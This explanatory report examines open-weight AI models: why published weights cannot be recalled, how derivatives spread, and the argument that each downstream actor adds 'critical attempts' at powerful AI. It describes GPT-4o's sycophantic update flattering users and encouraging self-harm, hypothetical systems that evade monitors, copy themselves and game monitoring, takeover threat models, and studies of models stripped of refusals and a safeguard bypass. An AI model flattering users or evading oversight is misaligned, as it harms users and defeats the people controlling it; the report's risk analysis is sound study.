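# Open-weight AI models and the number of critical attempts

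## Open weights, downstream actors and critical attempts

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published such models, and companies, universities and hobbyists run them on their own machines, adapt them and share the adapted versions. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and everyone else uses it as a service. Publishing weights spreads the benefits of an expensive technology widely, but it also takes away most of the developer's usual means of correcting a mistake, since nobody can recall the copies.

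Some people conclude from this that if humanity has to get very powerful AI right without a single disastrous failure, then each outsider who retrains such a model or builds an agent on it makes one more attempt at the same task. Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

### What a download contains and permits

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that calculates with them. Each weight sets how strongly one node in the network influences another, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished model is a set of files that can be copied at almost no cost.

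Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, fills 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, so it needs at least eleven of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $25,000 each (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight language model as of July 2026, has roughly seven times as many weights. People can rent the hardware instead of buying it, and small models run on a personal computer. Because the largest open models need so much hardware, Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

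A customer of a hosted service sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can filter what goes in and out, keep logs, check customers' identities, close accounts, or replace the model. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without any of these controls. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch them off. The holder can also change the weights, study the model's internals, run it without any outside record, and give copies to others. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) borrows five distinctive properties from Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, more customisation, local use and adaptation, and a developer who can neither withdraw the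 model nor monitor it. Many of these properties are also reasons people want open weights. A clinic can keep patient records on site, and a university lab can examine a near-frontier model without asking its developer.

The two kinds of access overlap a bit. Some developers let customers retrain a hosted model, and researchers have used such services to undo safeguards against harmful use. But the altered copy stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor and delete it.

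People often call all these models "open source", but for most of them the term is wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, holds that everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open source AI system for any purpose. Besides the weights, the developer must publish the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet these requirements, and their licence terms also fall short. In *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, Young (2026) traces the dispute over calling them open source back to the first Llama release in February 2023.

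Publishing a model's weights is the step that matters for who can attempt what, because even superficial changes can be enough to remove the model's refusals. The Open Source Initiative complains that weights alone limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". That is a fair complaint from someone who wants to rebuild a model or trace the source of a bias, but it would mislead as a guide to risk.

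### What people do with the weights

A downstream actor is any person or organisation that modifies, builds on or runs a model it did not train. When a downstream actor makes a new model out of existing weights, the result is a derivative model. Most of the work falls under five headings:

- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style.
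- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains while leaving the original weights alone. A volunteer might publish an adapter that improves a model's Welsh, for other people to attach to their own copies.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them, with no further training. A hobbyist might merge a derivative that is good at Korean with one that is good at programming, hoping for a model that does both.
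- Quantization is a form of compression that stores each weight in fewer bits. At 8 bits instead of 16, Llama 3.1 405B shrinks to 405 gigabytes and needs eight chips instead of eleven, with some possible loss of quality.
- A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can act as an agent. One simple scaffold hands the model a programming task, runs the code it writes, feeds back the error messages, and repeats until the tests pass.

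Adapters let a fine-tuner modify a model by training and sharing far fewer numbers than the model's weights contain. The weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the fine-tuner freezes a matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W.

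Unlike other downstream modifications, scaffolds leave the weights unchanged, and customers of closed models often build them too. People can therefore turn a model into an agent under either open release or hosted access. With open weights, however, the developer doesn't handle each request, so it can't notice what the agent is doing and cut it off.

### Failures that leave nobody to learn from them

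Engineers mostly learn by failing, and even very expensive failures teach something. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million mission. Mission controllers lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Nobody could fly out and repair it, but investigators survived to work out a probable cause, a leaking valve, and the designers of later probes could take account of it.

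Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing theorist of AI risk, wrote about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). He argued that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but at some point somebody runs a system strong enough that an alignment failure kills everyone, "and then we don't get to try again". He called this the first critical try.

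In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but said they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky also allows for some learning, so they disagree about how much of what researchers find in weak systems will still hold in strong ones.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, argues that being unable to learn from a failure is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time by practising where the stakes are lower, as they did with the moon landing.

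Carlsmith also made the notion more precise by tying it to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of an AI system or a set of them to disempower humanity if it tried. He distinguishes four kinds, depending on whether the systems act alone, together, or separately over a shorter or longer period. On this reading, the first critical try comes when human safety starts to depend on what AI systems choose to do, because limits on their abilities no longer protect anyone. People may not recognise that moment when it arrives. Even after the first test is passed, someone can build a still more powerful system, so there may be more than one critical try.

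### Attempts, critical attempts and the chain between them

An attempt is one actor building or running one AI system in a way that could go wrong. An attempt is critical if the system is capable enough that humanity might not recover from a failure.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A chatbot that crashes is a milder example of a failure that somebody notices and fixes.

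A criminal might remove the refusals from a downloaded model and use it to break into a hospital's network. People may suffer badly, and the criminal would still have the model. But society would still function. The hospital could isolate the infected machines and restore its records from offline backups, and other hospitals could fix the same vulnerability.

Whether an attempt is critical depends on what the system could do. Running a system that could evade its monitors, copy itself to new machines, and defeat all efforts to stop it is therefore a critical attempt, even if the system behaves perfectly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet combine such abilities reliably in the real world. They also reported that the length of task an agent can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, such a judgement quickly becomes outdated.

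The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt would succeed with some probability, so there may be a series of systems with increasing odds of success rather than a single system that crosses the boundary.

With these terms, the claim about open weights becomes a chain:

1. A developer publishes the weights of a capable model.
2. Other people copy them, beyond anyone's power to recall.
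3. Some of those people modify their copies, whether to remove safeguards or to add abilities.
4. Some run the results with tools, as agents that act in the world.
5. At least some of the resulting systems are above the critical level, so that running them is a critical attempt.

Modification is optional, since somebody can put an unmodified model in a scaffold. The fifth step is required for critical attempts, because without it the chain leads to many ordinary attempts, some of them harmful.

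Much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating three quantities as one: the number of actors able to run a model (N), the average number of attempts each of them makes (a), and the share of those attempts that involve a system above the critical level (c). The number of attempts is N × a, and the number of critical attempts is N × a × c. If 10,000 downstream actors each make five attempts with a model far below the critical level, there are 50,000 attempts, none of them critical. If a single company runs a takeover-capable system in twenty separate deployments, it makes twenty critical attempts on the simplest count.

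Open release raises N and very likely raises the total number of attempts. Its effect on critical attempts depends on c, which in turn depends on how capable the published model is and how much downstream builders can add to it. If the model is already above the critical threshold, almost every serious use becomes a critical attempt. If it is just below, whether uses become critical attempts depends on what builders add. N would probably grow even without open release. Yudkowsky wrote in the same 2022 essay that within two years of the leading actor becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

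Even the simplest count is open to challenge, because Carlsmith would treat many copies of the same weights working towards the same outcome as a single agent. On that view, the company's twenty deployments might amount to one large attempt. The more defects a thousand downstream copies share, the closer they are to one chance of failure rather than a thousand separate ones.

### Misuse and loss of control

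An attempt can fail through misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Loss of control is when AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The two can overlap, since someone might deliberately set an AI system to undermine human control. They should still be treated separately, partly because the critical level may differ between them. Models might be able to help someone build a catastrophic biological weapon long before they could take control themselves.

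The number of actors also matters differently for misuse and for loss of control. For misuse, one hostile person with enough skill and money may be enough, so each additional downloader adds to the chance that such a person has the model. The removal of safeguards is central to this risk. Loss of control doesn't require anyone to be hostile. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: sufficient capability, a tendency in the system to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Training a model to refuse criminals does little about any of these. Even a careful company could lose control of a model, though more actors probably means more careless deployments.

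Tse and colleagues extend the distinction by leaving loss of control off their list of risks that open release amplifies or alters, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. It is hard to see what such evidence would look like before a loss of control happened, and Z.AI itself publishes open models. The exclusion is also less clear-cut than it looks. Tse and colleagues still count loss of control among their red lines, the outcomes they regard as unacceptable. Their accident risks include flaws in a base model that spread to everything built on it, and one of their examples is the ability to game monitoring after deployment, which Bengio and colleagues treat as part of the problem of loss of control.

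## Why published weights cannot be recalled

The claim that nobody can recall a published model is probably the best-supported step in the argument, because it depends on how people copy files and hardly at all on predictions about AI. A developer that regrets a release can still take several measures, some of which work on most users, but none of them affects a copy on somebody else's disk.

### From one upload to many copies

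Developers usually release a model by uploading its weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The weights are often split over dozens of files and come with a small settings file that other software needs to load them. Anyone who downloads these files can then run the model offline. The software doesn't have to contact the developer when it starts, so the developer has no way to disable the downloaded copies and no record of who is running them.

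Some downloaders upload the files again, to their own accounts, to other sites or as a torrent. Torrent users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Other downloaders convert the weights into formats that suit different software, or compress them to fit on a laptop. Converted copies are harder to find. A hosting site can spot an exact re-upload by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, but a converted copy has a different checksum even though the model behaves almost identically.

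Copies of published weights can spread within hours. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the company's required toxicity testing. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft reacted about as fast as any developer could hope to, but if testers discover a dangerous ability months after a release, people will have had far longer to make copies.

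### What a developer can still do

Removing a model from its hosting site makes it harder to get, but people may still be able to recreate it. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, published GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on millions of posts from a 4chan message board known for hateful and extremist content, and he let the result post on that board without revealing that it was a bot. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it, which removed the easiest way to get it. But GPT-J, the posts and Kilcher's code were all public, so a competent person who had missed the download could make something very similar.

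Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with researchers whom it approved case by case. In early March 2023 somebody posted a download link on 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that torrents soon made the model easy to get. Somebody also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Later that month Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice, which GitHub applied to a network of 403 repositories. Those repositories held copies of a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves, and the notice did not affect the torrents.

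Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, because it makes copies harder to find. Motivated actors can still get the model if anyone has rehosted it or kept a copy. Careless or curious people mostly use whatever the main site offers, so a takedown could prevent many ordinary attempts, including some of the sloppy deployments that add to the risk of losing control of a model. It would do much less to stop someone who wants the model to hurt people.

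Revoking the licence achieves less than a takedown. A licence is a legal permission, and the files run with or without it. Many open models, including GPT-4chan, use the Apache 2.0 licence, under which the copyright permission is expressly irrevocable for anyone who follows the terms. Some companies write their own licences, which allow them to end a user's permission for breaking the rules. A business with customers and lawyers would take that seriously, but a criminal would have no reason to stop using the model.

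The developer can also publish a corrected version, but can't guarantee that even well-meaning users will adopt it. A firm that fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones and test the result, and an adapter made for the old weights may work badly with the new ones. If its product seems fine, the firm may put this off indefinitely. Anyone who likes the old model because of its flaw, such as a weak safeguard, will keep using it.

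Governments and courts can do more than a developer can, because they can compel hosting sites, cloud companies and businesses, and punish those who refuse. A legal order could probably end most open commercial use of a model in one country. Officials would still have to find the private copies, and they have little power over people abroad. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

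### How developers withdraw a hosted model

OpenAI took a few days to reverse an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. By Sunday staff could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

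OpenAI had tested the update before launch, and both its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It now suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests will presumably keep missing faults like this one, which is a large part of why the ability to undo a release matters.

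Casper and colleagues contrast this reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model also from OpenAI, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same files many times, but even a small fraction of 3 million is more copies than anyone could trace. If users had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the old one.

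Anthropic's case in June 2026 was more drastic. On Tuesday 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government's order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the shutdown was complete by the next day, when a US official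 confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, people could still get that particular help from many other models after the shutdown.

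Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access returned the next day, with the new classifier mandatory for all users.

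The order worked because every request passed through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If the developer of an open-weight model had received the same letter three days after release, it could have closed its own service and deleted its own uploads, but the copies other people had made would have kept working. The episode also helps explain why some people want a model that nobody can take away. Anthropic's customers lost a tool for more than two weeks over a dispute they had no part in. A foreign business with its own copy of an open model could keep using it after a recall. That would protect the business if the recall was a mistake, but if the recall was justified, nobody would be protected from what the business did with the model.

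### How far "irreversible" holds

The files stay available, but people may stop using them. Most users move on when a better or cheaper model appears. Large models are also expensive to run. The chips for an uncompressed Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $275,000, so most people who want a model of that size rely on a company that hosts it, and hosts can refuse. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible. If only a few companies are willing to host a very large model, a joint refusal might come fairly close to a recall for ordinary users.

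These limits are weakest for the people of most concern. Someone with money can rent enough chips, and they need fewer if they compress the model. Some capable models are already small. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. People who keep using an old model after everyone else has moved on may also be a concern, if they prefer it because newer models have better safeguards. It is hard to say how quickly a risky model would fall out of use because, as Casper and colleagues note, researchers struggle to track where open models spread and how people use them.

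An old model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, because people keep improving the software around it. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding software bugs. The open models did worse on harder targets, but a good harness (another name for a scaffold) closed most of the gap. One comparison on one kind of task can't show how far such gains go. But a developer can test a model before release only with the tools available then, and somebody may put the same weights into a much better scaffold two years later. The share of attempts above the critical level, c, can therefore rise after release, when the developer can do little to reduce the number of people who have the model.

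Flaws in published weights also persist. Bengio and colleagues expect downstream systems to inherit vulnerability to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave). When someone finds a new attack on a hosted model, the developer can try to block it for all users at once, as Anthropic did with its classifier. An attack on an open-weight model keeps working on each copy until the person running that copy addresses it, and many of these people will never hear of the problem.

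Attackers can also practise on old copies for as long as they like, with no provider watching for suspicious requests. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. So even a model that people no longer use for serious work could help someone attack a newer system.

### Closed weights can be stolen

A developer can withdraw a closed model only while nobody else has its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only somewhat reassuring, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not notice the theft or tell anyone. Weights can also leak without a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved outsiders, and one posted link was enough to start their spread.

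AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. Developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Theft would be serious because closed models are on average more capable than open ones. A thief could remove the safeguards from one of the strongest models and would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give its developer reasons to be careful.

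Theft may add fewer actors than publication. A government that stole a leading model would probably want to keep it to itself, which would add one actor or a few, while an open release might add thousands. But if the thief posted the weights online, they would be as hard to recall as weights published by a developer, and shutting down the official service would affect only legitimate customers.

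## How one release becomes many models and products

People who download a model often upload something they made from it, which other people then modify. These public derivatives are the most visible evidence of what downstream actors do, so they are the obvious starting point for estimating the number of actors (N) and the number of attempts each makes (a). A single family of models can have well over a hundred thousand derivatives, but the counts are hard to interpret. Many derivatives are the same model in a different file format, most have hardly any users, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff may never publish the result.

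### The family tree of Granite 3.1

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives on Hugging Face when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped its family in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Thirteen quantizations and five fine-tuned versions were made directly from the original. The other 128 derivatives all descended from two of those fine-tuned versions. The family spanned five generations, and anyone can still add to it.

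Laufer and colleagues found the same tendency across the site, where fine-tuned models are far more likely to have offspring than quantizations or adapters. This makes sense because people mostly compress a model to run it, and someone who wants to train it further can go back to the full weights. In many families, most people have modified the original directly, but a few lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long. Merged models have two or more parents, so a family that includes them is not strictly a tree, though merges are much rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

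The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth may have slowed only because people building something new had switched to newer base models, so the slowdown isn't evidence that people stopped using the older ones. The total number of models keeps rising because developers keep releasing new base models.

The study covered all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face at the time. Each model has tags, short labels for things like its licence, language and task, and an uploader can add one that names the parent model. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to link children to parents, so they could see only the relationships that uploaders had declared, and nothing on private servers. They also treated different sizes of the same release as separate families, because developers usually publish each size as its own base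 model. The real families are probably larger than the mapped ones.

### What derivatives keep and lose

Laufer and colleagues measured how much related models resemble each other by turning each model's tags into a list of numbers, one for each term. A term's number is higher if it appears often in that model's tags and lower if it is common across the whole site. The similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if the models have no terms in common.

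Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each child would on average be closer to its parent than to its siblings, so people who fine-tune the same model seem to change it in similar directions. But the tags don't record how a model behaves, so this result doesn't show how reliably a safeguard or a flaw passes from parent to child.

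The study provides more direct evidence about licences. In about 15% of roughly 320,000 parent–child pairs, the two models had different licences, and most of these changes were to more permissive terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which bans uses such as sexual chatbots. When a derivative's licence differs from Gemma's, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such a ban. Some uploaders are probably breaching the original terms, perhaps without realising it. Someone who downloads a grandchild labelled Apache 2.0 may never learn that the first developer restricted its use.

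Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. A model card is the page where a developer describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and what risks it carries, and on average the parent's card is about twice as long as the child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that the fine-tuning software wrote at least part of the text. Someone who has only changed the file format may have little to add, but a fine-tuner who has changed the model's behaviour has a lot to explain, and many apparently don't explain it.

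Builders often know little about the model they start from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Someone who fine-tunes one of the other models can test its behavior but can't inspect its training data.

### Millions of models, most of them barely used

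Hugging Face published its latest figures on 30 November 2026, in Reynolds' *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised them the next day in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The analyst firm Constellation Research and the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reported the figures from Hugging Face's summer edition.

| On Hugging Face | Summer 2026 report | Fall 2026 report |
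|---|---|---|
| Public models | 2.96 million | over 3 million |
| Hosted apps | 1.44 million | 1.5 million |
| Derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models | 151,448 | over 170,000 |

The site gained about 2 million repositories, which are folders that each hold one upload, in the first ten months of 2026. That figure must include datasets and apps, because the number of models rose by only about 600,000 over roughly the same period. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, so uploads can rise without a similar rise in the number of people uploading.

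Qwen has the most derivatives of any model family. In the summer count, it had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined, and Google was second with 82,506. From January through July, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, fast enough to take the total past 170,000 by autumn.

Alibaba has claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted in the summer. Both numbers could be right. Hugging Face counted models on its own site, where the link to a parent model depends largely on what the uploader declares. Alibaba probably included models on its own hosting site, ModelScope, and perhaps elsewhere. The total also depends on how one counts derivatives of derivatives. According to the summer report, the third-largest source of derivatives is a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers'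 models, many of them Qwen's. If somebody fine-tunes one of those versions, one analyst may credit the result to Qwen and another to the account. A company promoting its models has a reason to prefer the widest definition. Even Hugging Face's narrower count measures uploads, which are not all different AI systems.

Most uploads also get few downloads. In the summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime, while 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues found a similar imbalance using the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

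These two results are not fully consistent. If 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, only about 426,000 had 200 or more, half as many as Longpre and colleagues had found a year earlier. The two teams presumably counted downloads differently. The exact share of rarely downloaded models is therefore uncertain, but in both counts a minority of models gets nearly all the use.

Downloads are the best public measure of how much a model is used, but not a very good one. Some programs download a model automatically whenever their developers test a change, even though nobody then uses it. This inflates the counts for old models in particular, so Longpre and colleagues based many of their results on downloads within a year of a model's creation. Downloads can also understate use, since a hosting company can download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers.

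Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Many of these small models don't generate text. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model on the site detected explicit images, and the model with the most direct derivatives was an image generator.

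That makes total downloads a poor guide to who is experimenting with the most capable models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models published in April, tracks a selected set of models because small specialised ones can otherwise dominate the download and fine-tuning numbers. The 1% shouldn't be too reassuring, though, because the models most likely to be dangerous are among the largest, and few people download hundreds of gigabytes without planning to use them.

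### Who makes the derivatives

Longpre and colleagues found that models uploaded by companies drew 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025. Over the same period, the share for those uploaded by individuals with no declared affiliation rose from about 17% to 39%. Three organisations that mostly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently or with particular software accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

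Large companies repackage models too. According to the summer report, most American releases with more than 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new model repositories in that time, more than anyone else, and much of this work adapted models to the companies' own chips. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but released no original model of that size. Such conversions can increase the number of users without introducing a new kind of model.

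Most downstream actors never upload a model. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. Even if every model came from a different user, only about one user in six would have uploaded one. The rest run other people's models, build products with them or modify them privately. Some of those products are visible as hosted apps. Among new apps that Hugging Face could classify, about 20% involved agents, tools or the connections between them in the first nine months of 2026, up from 3% in 2024. Each app may be a demonstration that one person tried once, but the trend is towards software that takes actions as well as answering questions.

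### Models stripped of their safeguards

A small part of this activity consists of removing the refusals that developers train into their models. The security company 10a Labs tried to measure it in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covering January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for dozens of telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 accounts already known for such models. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, sort the candidates, and it rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were:

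- 3,471 originals, in which somebody had deliberately weakened a model's refusals
- 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed so that they run on ordinary computers
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets classed as malicious

On these figures, about one in 200 model repositories on the site is a stripped model or a copy of one. The researchers found them largely by searching for keywords, so they will have missed uploads that aren't labeled as such.

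Making the models and redistributing them are largely separate activities. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Production is spread across many accounts, and 61% of producers published a single model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the repackaged copies. One of the three describes itself as part of the team behind another. Some redistributors take public requests and process them with partly automated software. Not all redistributors specialise in stripped models, which made up only 6% of one of the three accounts' output of more than 26,000 models.

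Each original has 2.4 repackaged copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine for each. Deleting an original does not remove its copies, as with any withdrawn model. One of the three large redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, along with the 936 copies it had published, but 10a Labs say those models are still available as copies elsewhere. Even so, 10a Labs point out that acting against a few redistributors would affect far more of the supply than acting against the same number of producers, though anyone with some skill could still compress an original themselves.

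Producers published stripped models much faster after somebody automated the work. Removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally until November 2025, when a new tool reduced the process to one typed command. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, compared with about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

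The tool probably explains much of the increase, but not necessarily all of it. In the first quarter of 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held for the whole period, people were still making about 155 models a month by other or unknown methods, well above the old total. Many uploaders don't state how they made their models, so some of those 155 may have been made with the tool. More capable base models and growing demand could have contributed too.

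10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that integrate or recommend a stripped model or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software another 16%. The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covers tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. They called the other 75% ambiguous because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, both security testers and criminals may want a model that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks.

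New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the new removal tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to a registry that made stripped models easy to install. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mostly because the registry offers it by default. Builders seem to care more about convenience than about a choice of thousands of models. If so, the jump from 89 to 338 originals a month may have increased use much less than supply.

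Few of the applications look popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a like), an average of seven each. But a criminal's tool can do harm without being popular, and the most serious users have little reason to publish their code. The researchers could not see private repositories or systems that people host themselves, and they did not cover ModelScope.

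The classifications are the weakest part of the study. GPT-5 made them in a single pass, no human checked a sample against the repositories, and the researchers did not measure how often GPT-5 was wrong. An error rate of a few percentage points wouldn't change the overall findings, but it could easily change a figure such as the 25%. 10a Labs also counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. Two producers who run the same tool on the same base model may upload nearly identical models, and 10a Labs would count both as originals.

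With those cautions, the study gives a rough lower bound of 1,055 accounts that deliberately weakened models' refusals and published the results, averaging about 3.3 models each. Presumably many more people downloaded those models, and the number who did something dangerous with them is unknown.

### Why a safety evaluation does not carry over

Before releasing a model, a developer may test how often it refuses harmful requests, how much it could help with a cyberattack, or whether it misleads users. The results apply to one set of weights at one level of precision, run with particular instructions and tools. A derivative can differ in all of these.

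Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with serious crimes. A chemist fine-tunes the model on research papers. A hobbyist merges the chemist's version with one whose refusals somebody has removed. A redistributor compresses the merged model to a quarter of its size, and a student puts it into a scaffold that lets it search the web and run code. The developer measured the 98% before all four changes, so the figure is out of date. The student may not know about it, because the model card on the last upload describes only the compression.

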